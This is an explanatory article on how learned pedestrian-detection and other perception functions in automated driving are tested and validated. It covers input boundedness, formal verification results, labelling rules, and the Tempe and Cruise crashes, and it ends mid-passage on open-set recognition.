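# Validating learned perception for automated driving when sensor inputs and outputs are not fully bounded

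## What a learned perception function does and what validating it means

A perception function is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including the class and position of nearby objects. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, plans its movements from that description. If the description leaves out a pedestrian, the planning software has no basis for braking to avoid that person.

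Automated vehicles typically carry cameras, radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves) and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes how algorithms, most of them built by machine learning, usually combine the raw signals into a "world model". This model typically contains a list of objects, with one entry for each road user or other movable thing near the vehicle. The list can be wrong about existence (a person is missing from it, or an entry corresponds to nobody), state (a car's listed speed is too low) or class (a pedestrian appears as a cyclist). Research on the safety of these functions often uses pedestrian detection as its example.

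### From camera frame to braking decision

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Its design, data and test results are published, so readers can inspect its pedestrian detector from end to end. SMIRK is driver assistance, not an ADS, because a human drives and the software can only brake. Its path from image to decision is still a good guide to how larger systems work.

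The camera delivers ten frames per second, each 752 by 480 pixels. A neural network called YOLOv5 divides each frame into a grid and computes candidate boxes, rectangles that may enclose an object, for each cell. It gives every candidate a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a score for each class of object in the training data. SMIRK has a single class, pedestrian. Several candidates usually surround the same person, so the software compares overlapping boxes and deletes the duplicates.

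The detector then discards candidate boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold, which is 0.448 in SMIRK. Borg and colleagues chose this value empirically, to keep false alarms on their development images within one per thousand images. A lower threshold would keep more real pedestrians but also more false detections, such as traffic cones. The remaining boxes form the object list for that frame.

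A single frame does not show whether a person is walking towards the road or away from it. Tracking links detections of the same object across frames, which gives its speed and direction and can maintain the track through a frame in which the detector missed the object. In *nuScenes Revisited* (2025), Fong, Liong and colleagues discuss two tracking measures that bear directly on driving. Track initialization duration is the time from an object's first appearance to its first detection, and longest gap duration is the longest stretch in which the tracker loses an object. Both come from nuScenes, a public data set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the data set, reports that the top entry in the 2019 nuScenes tracking challenge scored 0.96 seconds for track initialization and 1.38 seconds for longest gap. A car at 50 km/h covers about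 19 metres in 1.38 seconds.

The braking decision also depends on the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. For a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a pedestrian standing 40 metres ahead, it is 2.9 seconds. SMIRK's radar tracks objects continuously, and when the time to collision for one of them falls below four seconds, the software sends the latest camera frame to the pedestrian detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian, an anomaly detector rejects the image if it differs too much from the training images, and hand-written rules reject physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full force.

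### Counting errors

A miss, or false negative, is a real object that the function does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of an object that is not there. Recall is the share of real objects that the function reports, and precision is the share of its reports that match real objects.

Suppose a set of test images shows ten pedestrians and a detector returns nine boxes. Eight of them enclose pedestrians and the ninth encloses a traffic cone, so two pedestrians have no box. Recall is 8/10, or 80%, and the miss rate is 20%. Precision is 8/9, or 89%.

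This count depends on a rule for when a box "encloses" a pedestrian. The common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted box and the true box share divided by the area they cover together. For example, suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the prediction counts as correct. If the predicted box were another 10 pixels to the right, the IoU would drop to 2,000/6,000, or 0.33. Most scoring schemes would then record a false alarm and a miss, although the prediction would still cover half of the true box.

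Borg and colleagues show two such cases in SMIRK's results, predictions with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.4. Both count as false alarms under their rule, but they point out that braking would have been the right response to either. Good detection also does not guarantee that the car avoids a collision. In 25 simulated runs with a pedestrian on a collision course, the system recognised the pedestrian at the first possible frame every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two runs because the pedestrian started too close.

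Hoss and colleagues point out that nearly all the standard metrics measure average similarity to a reference data set and take no account of danger. A miss counts the same whether the person is in the car's path or on a lawn 70 metres away. An average can also hide misses concentrated in situations important to emergency braking, such as a person stepping into view from the side. SMIRK's recall on its internal test images was 99.86%, but it was 78% for pedestrians entering or leaving the camera's view, whose bounding boxes touched the edge of the image. Those images made up about 0.6% of the set and produced 169 of its 191 misses.

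Misses and false alarms also trade off against each other. On images the developers had never used, SMIRK's anomaly detector cut false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23. But it also rejected real pedestrians, and the miss rate within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%. The system met the 7% limit set by Borg and colleagues with or without the detector. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on how often needless braking injures someone, which no detection metric measures.

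### Behaviour that comes from examples

SMIRK's four-second rule is ordinary code, so a reviewer can read it and confirm that it matches the written requirement. Nobody can review the detector this way, because no line of the program defines a pedestrian. The detector has 191 layers and about 7.5 million numerical parameters. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, set their values by running labelled images through the network, measuring how far the output boxes were from the labelled ones, and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to shrink the difference.

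Hoss and colleagues report that a network can be only partly checked against a written definition of a pedestrian, because rules that state necessary or sufficient conditions capture only some of the concept. Machine learning engineers specify the concept by supplying examples. This is hard to reconcile with ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, which assumes a full specification.

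The examples can be of very few kinds. SMIRK's training images showed three simulated adults: a man in casual clothes, a man in business dress and a woman in business casual. Those three figures, shown at many distances and angles, were the network's specification. The independent testers then tried figures absent from training, including a child. The system found the child in 99.4% of images within 80 metres. Recall fell to 76% beyond 80 metres, which is outside the range for which Borg and colleagues had set requirements. The testers had to measure these rates because they could not have learned them by reading the model. The rates apply only to upright figures, since SMIRK's requirements exclude people who are sitting or lying on the road.

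Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* that because a learned function's behaviour comes from data, engineers find it harder to predict and validate in situations the data did not include. They add that high accuracy on known data does not mean the function is safe.

### Meeting the requirement and having the right requirement

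Verification means checking that a function meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that a function that meets them is safe enough in real use, and therefore that the requirements were right. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, makes a similar distinction. In Borg and colleagues' summary, verification involves testing known hazardous scenarios, while validation involves looking for unknown ones and estimating how likely they are.

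A detector might have a written requirement of 95% recall. If the test set has 10,000 labelled pedestrians, none of them in a wheelchair, and the detector finds 9,700, its recall is 97% and it correctly passes verification. But the test doesn't measure how well it detects wheelchair users, so it could find all of them or none. A validation team has to notice that wheelchair users cross the streets where the vehicle will drive, and that the requirement lets a detector pass without being tested on any.

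Real benchmarks have this gap. The nuScenes annotators labelled 23 classes of object. For the detection challenge, the organisers merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. *nuScenes* lists the wheelchair, stroller and "personal mobility" classes as "void". That is defensible for a contest that ranks algorithms, but it would be a poor choice for a safety test.

Putting the wheelchair users back would not be enough. The *data card nuScenes*, a table of annotation counts, lists 503 wheelchair boxes among roughly 222,000 boxes in all its human categories, or 0.23%. A detector that found 97% of everyone else but no wheelchair users would have an overall recall of 96.8%, still well above the target. Wheelchair users need their own requirement and enough test images to check it.

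The challenge does include children, but their results are diluted in the same way. Its "pedestrian" class merges 2,066 boxes for children with 208,240 for adults, so adults dominate the score, as *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) points out. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), a test of eight pedestrian detectors, reports a 20.14% higher miss rate for children than for adults. The researchers could measure that gap because they had age labels. Labels for other groups may not exist, and *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) describes vulnerable road users as underrepresented in most, if not all, popular pedestrian data sets.

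### Stated conditions, open streets and the safety case

Developers limit the problem by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, light, speed and traffic conditions under which they design a driving system to work. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small: a single-lane rural asphalt road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. An ODD for a city lists far more conditions but is still coarse, because nobody can specify every detail of how even one intersection looks, as Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*.

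A city street is also an open context, an environment that may change and whose relevant objects and events nobody can fully list in advance. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which developers had not foreseen. Many detection data sets contain no electric scooters, and a detector trained on such data would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. The object list would then include the rider, but in a class that usually moves at walking pace.

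A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The one for SMIRK's pedestrian recognition rests on 34 items, from data requirements to logs of erroneous behaviour. Safety cases have recently gained legal weight because the United Nations rules for driverless vehicles of June 2026 are built around them, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft rules, contrasts this approach with a single pass mark for performance.

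Any such argument must use a finite number of tests to support a claim about everything the vehicle will meet. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues could do this almost by enumeration. They combined eight human figures with set walking speeds, directions and starting positions to get 4,928 scenarios, and the simulator supplied the correct answer for every frame. On a city street, no one can list all the combinations, and the correct answer may itself be in dispute, as with the scooter rider. What must engineers know about a perception function's possible inputs and outputs before its test results justify trusting it on the road?

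## What it means for sensor inputs to be bounded

Engineers use the word "bounded" for sensor inputs in three different senses:

- The signal has a finite range. A camera, for example, can deliver only a fixed number of different images.
- Engineers can list the real-world causes of variation that matter for safety, with the range of each.
- Engineers also know how often each of those conditions occurs in real driving.

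### A finite signal

Every digital sensor has a finite range of values. A one-megapixel colour image has a million pixels, each with three 8-bit colour channels, for a total of 24 million bits. The camera can therefore deliver 2^24,000,000 different images, a number with about 7.2 million digits. If a computer had checked a billion images every second since the Big Bang, the number checked would have only 27 digits.

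Almost all of the images that the data format allows look like the static on an untuned television, and no camera on a road will produce them. Tests need to cover the images that cameras do record on streets, but the format can't be used to identify those. The finite range still has modest uses, since software can reject a frame of the wrong size and the proof methods described below need a numerical range to work on.

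### Signals and the situations behind them

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), extends the existing vehicle safety standards to functions built with AI. Developers following it should define the function's input space. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive their safety requirements partly from this definition.

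Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the specification to a traffic-sign detector and divides the input space in two. The syntactic input space is every signal the sensor could deliver in its data format, such as every possible image of a given size. The semantic input space is every real-world situation that could produce those signals, and Hawkins defines it through the operational design domain.

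A small change in the scene can be a large change in the image, and vice versa. When a street lamp goes out, only one thing in the scene changes, but nearly every pixel may get darker. When a distant pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, perhaps a few hundred pixels out of a million change, but those are the pixels that matter for braking.

A semantic input space is a bounded input domain if engineers can list its safety-relevant sources of variation and give the range of each. They rarely have this list at the start. Hawkins describes a definition of the domain that grows in steps as engineers learn which features of the environment affect the function's output. The list therefore comes partly from testing. For example, a team may not know how much detail it needs about glare until it has seen how glare affects its network.

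### How often each condition occurs

A complete list of conditions still doesn't give a failure rate. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts from an ideal requirement:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A(i) means that the input meets the assumptions about the operating conditions, M(i) is the system's output, and G is the guarantee that the output must satisfy, such as reporting a pedestrian within a critical distance. In words, the guarantee must hold for every input that meets the assumptions. Burton notes that engineers cannot prove this for all possible inputs in practice, so he replaces it with a requirement on probability:

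(sum of P(i) over inputs where A and G hold) / (sum of P(i) over inputs where A holds) ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of meeting input i within the operational design domain, and AC is the acceptance criterion, the smallest acceptable probability that the guarantee holds.

The result depends heavily on P. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 10% on rainy nights. If rainy nights account for 2% of its encounters with pedestrians, it misses 1.18% overall (0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10%). If they account for 20%, the same detector with the same test results misses 2.8%.

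Burton argues that nobody can characterise P perfectly for a system as complex as automated driving. Any measured failure rate therefore only approximates the rate on the road. Simply counting failures in a test set treats every test input as equally likely, so the test set needs roughly the same mix of conditions as the road.

### Detecting a dry road from tyre noise

Burton also led a project on a much simpler function, and the project shows how far a team can get by listing causes. Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues describe this work, by the Munich research institute Fraunhofer IKS and the carmaker Porsche, in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*. Microphones in the wheel housings record tyre noise, and a learned classifier decides in real time whether the road is dry, meaning there is no material between the tyre and the road surface. The car uses the result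 to adjust systems such as the suspension or spoiler.

In earlier versions, limits elsewhere in the car restricted what these systems could do with the answer, so a wrong one posed little danger. The team wanted to examine the effect of relaxing those limits to get more benefit from the function. Relaxing them gave the classifier its own safety requirement, that it must not report "dry" on a road that is not dry. The requirement is rated ASIL B, the second lowest of the four safety integrity levels in ISO 26262. The opposite error, reporting a dry road as not dry, only makes the car more cautious.

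The team then looked for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that make a fault-free system behave dangerously because of a limit in its design or training. They identified three main influences on the sound: the tyre, the road surface and the medium the sound travels through. They broke these down into physical properties, which for tyres included the rubber mixture, pressure and dimensions. Each property could take only physically realistic values, such as tyre sizes that manufacturers make. The "domain model" consisted of every feasible combination of these values.

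Even this function had too many combinations to test. (Ten properties with five values each would already give almost ten million.) Experts therefore pruned the list. For tyre dimensions, they kept only the smallest and largest sizes. They dropped other combinations because they could find no way in which the properties interacted to affect performance. This judgement is reasonable but could be wrong. If a certain tyre on a certain wet surface sounded like a dry road, although neither caused trouble separately, the pruned tests could miss it.

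The choice of classifier made the pruning easier to defend. During training, the algorithm extracts features from the audio and builds prototypes, which are typical feature patterns for "dry" and "not dry". It places the prototypes as far apart as it can and sets a distance threshold around the dry one. While the car is driving, the algorithm uses a fitted polynomial to adapt the dry prototype to the current situation, then measures the new sound's distance from it. It classifies the sound as "dry" if the distance is within the threshold and as "not dry" otherwise.

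Engineers could inspect the prototypes and check that they matched known properties of the two kinds of sound. They could also analyse how the output depended on each feature, and they found no region where a tiny change in the sound caused a drastic change in the output. As a result, they had fewer dimensions to cover in field tests, an advantage that a deep neural network does not offer. However, the method generalised poorly to completely new types of road surface, and in some situations the adaptation moved the dry prototype slightly towards the sounds of non-dry roads.

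The team tested the function in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads. When they found an anomaly that the domain model could not explain, they revised the model. The list of causes was therefore a hypothesis that field tests could show to be incomplete. Burton and colleagues considered their safety argument convincing, but they left open how fine-grained a domain model must be and what statistical result should be enough to stop testing. They also recommended an outside review.

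### From parking garages to city streets

Other driving functions are harder to bound than tyre noise, to different degrees. Much depends on who controls the surroundings.

Automated parking is relatively close to the tyre-noise case in how bounded its inputs are. The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues summarise in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, cover automated parking only within predefined facilities. The system may use equipment in the building, such as markers that help the car locate itself. An operator can therefore fix and document the layout and lighting. But the operator cannot list everyone who might walk between the cars, so the inputs for detecting pedestrians are less bounded than those for detecting markers.

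Motorway lane detection has a narrow target because road authorities prescribe the colour, width and spacing of lane markings. Engineers can list these properties, along with curvature, weather and light. It is harder to control how the markings age, or to list every pattern that roadworks, snow or old, half-removed paint could produce.

The inputs to pedestrian detection in cities are far from bounded. Régnier and colleagues describe the operating conditions of an automated urban shuttle as including all mobile objects found in a city, whether or not the system has a class for them, and all weather and light conditions, which gives testers no usable limit. Engineers can measure rain, darkness and distance, but a pedestrian's appearance also depends on clothing, posture, luggage and whatever hides part of the body, and new products such as electric scooters keep adding to the list. How often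 each variation occurs is just as uncertain, since it depends on the district, season and hour.

### What formal verification proves

Tests check one input at a time. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove a statement about a whole set of inputs, most often that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of one example. For an example image x₀, a network f and a distance ε, the property is:

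for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε: argmax f(x) = argmax f(x₀)

Here argmax picks the class with the highest score, and ‖ ‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value. If ε is 1/255 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, each colour value may move up or down by at most one of its 256 levels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a single proof can cover up to 3 to the power of 3,072 images. That number has 1,466 digits, and no test campaign could cover that many images.

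The tools do this by calculating with ranges. Suppose that part of a network computes max(0, 2a − b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result then lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If this is the score for "pedestrian", and a similar calculation shows that the score for "background" never exceeds 0.4, no image in the region can change the answer. In a large network, these ranges often grow too wide to show whether the answer can change. The tool then splits the problem into smaller cases and recalculates until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

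An annual competition measures the progress of these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 25 sets of problems. The table gives some of these results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Inputs that may vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 13,000 parameters | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
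| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | from one pixel to the whole image | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, up to 76,000 parameters | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

Size alone does not decide whether a proof succeeds. The tool settled every problem for the largest network, although some of those problems let only a few pixels change. It failed on over a third of the problems for transformers, a more complicated design, even though these networks were tiny. (The organisers of that set had removed the easy problems beforehand.)

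The YOLO result is the closest to pedestrian detection. The tool had to prove that the network would still detect the same object with enough confidence in at least one box. Another tool reported proofs for 71 of the 72 problems, but one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. The images were 52 by 52 pixels, and a frame from SMIRK, the emergency braking system described earlier, has over 130 times as many.

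For the traffic-sign networks, by contrast, the property was usually false. They classified between 82% and 96% of test images of German road signs correctly, but in 43 of 45 cases the tool found a slightly altered image that changed the classification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) again compare the tools by speed and by the size of the problems they can handle in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

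### Why these proofs do not cover a street

Each of these image proofs applies to a small region around one image. At SMIRK's ten frames per second, a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between frames, and most of the edges in the picture shift. If the outline of a dark coat moves by one pixel against a light wall, the value of a pixel at the edge can change by more than 100 levels, while a proof with ε = 1/255 allows a change of only one level. A proof for one frame therefore generally doesn't cover the next frame of the same pedestrian, let alone an image of a different pedestrian.

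The property also concerns consistency, not correctness. If the detector misses a person in the example image, a successful proof shows that it misses that person in every nearby image too.

Some researchers define the region by a physical change instead of a change in pixel values. In one set of problems in the 2025 competition, the task is to determine whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves slightly. The winning tool proved 94 of the 100 cases. However, the movements were on the order of a few ten-thousandths of a degree or a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

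Bounding haze allows larger changes to an image than bounding pixel values. Hawkins's example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.9 for stop signs, a score that combines recall, precision and the position of the boxes. He uses DeepCert, a method that provides evidence from both tests and formal verification, to measure how much artificial haze the detector tolerates. The chosen model kept the required score up to a haze level of 0.5. This is more useful to a safety engineer than a limit on pixel values because it relates to a condition that drivers meet. But the score is an average, so the detector can achieve it and still miss individual signs. The artificial haze is also only a substitute for real fog, which thickens with distance and scatters headlamp light. The result covers one listed cause of variation and cannot show that the list is complete.

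A further approach is to generate the camera images with a neural network. In another set of competition problems, a generator network turns five numbers into an image of a vehicle ahead. One number is the distance to the vehicle, and the other four vary the surroundings. The tools check whether a second network recovers the right distance from the image for every combination of the five numbers within small ranges. The winning tool settled all 21 problems, with 9 proofs and 12 counterexamples. These proofs cover a range of situations, but only those the generator can produce, in images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. Someone would still have to show that the generator can produce images of everything that happens on a street.

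The aircraft network in the table avoids this difficulty because its five inputs are physical quantities that describe the state of the aircraft. A range for each input therefore defines a set of real situations, and a proof can cover the whole set without starting from a recorded example. A camera's inputs are pixel values, and no known formula defines exactly the set of images that contain a pedestrian. Engineers therefore cannot state "the detector finds every pedestrian" in a form that a verification tool could prove.

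## What it means for outputs to be fixed in advance

Testers can mark a perception function's output correct or incorrect only if someone has decided what the correct output is. Outputs are fixed in advance if developers decide the full set of possible outputs before training and have a rule that gives the correct one for each input. For a safety function, engineers also want a safe default, an output that does no harm when the function's confidence is low. A function can have any one of these (the fixed set, the rule or the safe default) without the other two.

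### Signs, road surfaces and pedestrians

Each country's law fixes which traffic signs exist, so the list of signs is closed. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), which introduced a set of labelled street images, limits the class "traffic sign" to signs that a state or city authority has installed to inform road users. There is also a decision rule for identifying a sign, because the authority can look up which one it installed even if mud covers it.

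However, the list holds only for one country at one time. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a previously unseen sign that requires drivers to stop. A network trained without similar signs may fail to recognise it, although mistaking it for another sign that also requires stopping is not dangerous. No single default is safe for every unreadable sign. Treating them all as stop signs might be cautious at a quiet junction but would be dangerous on a motorway.

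The tyre-noise classifier described earlier meets all three requirements. It has two possible outputs, an engineer can inspect the road for anything between the surface and the tyre, and "not dry" only makes the car more cautious.

A closed list of outputs is harder to define for pedestrians than for the road surface. "Dry" and "not dry" are enough for the road surface because the car can respond to water, snow and leaves in the same way. "Pedestrian" and "anything else" also cover every possible object, but they put an electric scooter rider in the same class as a plastic bag, and the car needs to respond to those differently. A longer list separates the two but creates more borderline cases, and the decision rule has to settle each of them.

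### Who counts as a pedestrian

In practice, the decision rule is a set of written instructions for annotators, the people who label training and test images. Cityscapes has a "person" class for people who would mainly use their legs to move, and a "rider" class for people who would rely on a device. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs et al., 2018) labels over 238,000 people in images from 31 European cities. *CityPersons* (2017) adds bounding boxes for pedestrians to the Cityscapes images, and *SemanticKITTI* (2019) labels individual lidar points. The table shows how labels for the same cases differ between such rules.

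| Case | One treatment | Another treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Person pushing a bicycle | "Person" (Cityscapes) | "Bicyclist", like anyone within arm's reach of a bicycle (*SemanticKITTI*) |
| Wheelchair user | "Rider" (Cityscapes, EuroCity Persons) | Left out of the detection challenge (nuScenes) |
| Child half hidden by a car | Outline of the visible part (Cityscapes) | Box around the estimated whole body (EuroCity Persons) |
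| Person lying on the road | "Person", which includes any unusual pose (*SemanticKITTI*) | Labelled, but ignored in scoring (EuroCity Persons) |
| Reflection or poster of a person | Separate class; reporting a pedestrian there is a false alarm (EuroCity Persons) | Marked as a region to ignore (*CityPersons*) |

Most of these rules have a practical reason. For example, *SemanticKITTI* has no separate rider class because a single lidar scan contains too few points to tell a rider from the vehicle. But a detector that learned one set of rules can be marked wrong under another for an answer that was correct in training. The scooter rider from the opening section, whether the kick scooter is electric or not, is a pedestrian under the labelling rules of the robotaxi company Waymo, which *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reproduces, but a rider under the Cityscapes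 rules.

Annotators also need to know what to include in a person's label. Waymo's label includes an umbrella or small handbag that the pedestrian is carrying, but not a bicycle that the pedestrian is pushing. An adult holding a small child gets a single label, but a child in a pushchair gets a separate one, so the number of labelled people in a test set depends partly on whether children are held or in pushchairs. For wheelchair users, *SearchAD* (2026), a data set of rare objects, specifies one box around both the person and the chair, whereas Braun and colleagues drew two boxes.

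Such a choice can change a test result, as in the case of the half-hidden child. Suppose the child's whole body would be 40 pixels wide and 100 high in the image, and a parked car hides the lower 60 pixels. If the detector draws a perfect box around the visible part, the box covers 40 × 40 = 1,600 pixels. The whole-body label covers 4,000, so the intersection over union is 0.4. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the test records a miss and a false alarm, even though the detector found the child.

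Braun and colleagues labelled people who were sitting or lying down, but their scoring rule counts detections of them as neither correct nor false. A detector that missed everyone lying on the road would therefore get the same score as one that found them all.

Annotators also break their own rules. A separate team checked the EuroCity Persons labels, but *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving data sets, found reflections and posters labelled as groups of distant people. It also found a scooter rider labelled as a pedestrian, with the scooter left out.

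These rules guide human annotators but do not supply the formula that verification tools lack. CEA List's *Trusted AI* (2020), a summary of work at the French research institute, states that a pedestrian cannot be described mathematically.

The underlying paper, *CAMUS* (2019), proposes making a simulator part of the specification instead. The simulator g turns a scene description s into an image g(s), and the network f has to recover what the simulator put there:

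for every scene s that contains a pedestrian: f(g(s)) = "pedestrian"

A verification tool can work with this statement because both f and g are programs. CEA List reported a proof of concept on a small, purpose-built simulator. The method replaces the missing definition of a pedestrian with the set of things the simulator draws as pedestrians, so it has the same limit as the image generators described earlier.

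### Tempe, 2018: a class that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was driving itself at about 70 km/h with a human operator on board. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had classified her. The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".

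| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
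| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

The sensors detected her in good time, and the software tracked her until the impact. The error was in how the software used her class to predict her path. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever her class changed, it also stopped using her earlier positions in its prediction, and those positions were the evidence that she was crossing the road.

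The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software assigned such pedestrians no destination. It could still have predicted the woman's crossing from her measured speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

Under *SemanticKITTI*'s rule, "bicyclist" would have been the right class for her. A test that compared only labels could therefore have marked the software's output 2.6 seconds before the impact as correct, even though the software predicted that she would stay where she was.

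Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### San Francisco, 2023: a person the software lost

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In a filing with a California regulator, Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline.

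The taxi had tracked the woman for more than 30 seconds before the other car hit her. It dropped the track two seconds before its own impact and after that classified her only intermittently. It sent a braking command a quarter of a second before the impact because it had detected occupied space ahead, which it treated as a possible vulnerable road user. The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h.

Cruise publicly called this impact unavoidable. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's finding that the taxi could have avoided touching her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. She was then about 6.6 metres ahead. At the taxi's speed of 8.2 metres per second, stopping at 8 m/s² takes 4.2 metres, leaving the system roughly 0.3 seconds to react. Cruise staff had called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an event. Koopman replies that at least some human drivers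 would have braked or swerved.

The taxi ran over the woman and stopped, but its collision detection system misidentified the impact as a side collision. About a twentieth of a second later, the taxi began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Her feet and lower legs were in view of one of its cameras throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs, but it neither classified nor tracked them. The taxi stopped because it detected a wheel slipping. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

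Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". The EuroCity Persons score largely excludes people in that position.

### Why braking is not a free default

Pulling over was meant to be a safe default. Engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop, which need not minimise risk. In this case, the manoeuvre added to the woman's injuries.

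A driver assistance system can default to doing nothing and leave the driving to the human. Braun and colleagues note that such systems can therefore get by with detecting about 90% of people, as long as false alarms are almost zero. An automated driving system has no driver to fall back on. If its detection of a person ahead is uncertain, it must still either drive on or slow down, and either action can hurt someone.

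If a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 7 m/s² for a pedestrian who is not there, it stops in about 14 metres. If a second car is following one second behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard, the second car hits the first at about 35 km/h. By contrast, the tyre-noise function could output "not dry" for an entire journey without endangering anyone.

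Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms. When their software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. If, after that delay, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In the Tempe crash, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact.

The concern was reasonable, but the remedy had a drawback. The car's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, and Volvo simulated how it would have performed. In the simulation, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. This is a best case because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test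 vehicles in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. That count covers all causes, so it does not show how often needless braking was to blame.

### Loosening the list of answers

Developers have several ways to handle objects that do not fit a fixed list. Each of them makes something harder to test.

The simplest option is to add an "unknown object" class. *SemanticKITTI* has fallback classes for unclear cases and for objects with no class of their own, such as advertising columns, mainly because they made labelling easier. A high score on such a class shows that the network recognises the leftover objects in that data set, but the next unknown object may look nothing like them. The Tempe crash also showed that the class is of little use unless the planning software responds sensibly to it.

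Open-set recognition tries to detect that an object belongs to none of the known classes. Many networks cannot do this by themselves because they convert their raw scores z into shares with the softmax formula:

share of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes j)

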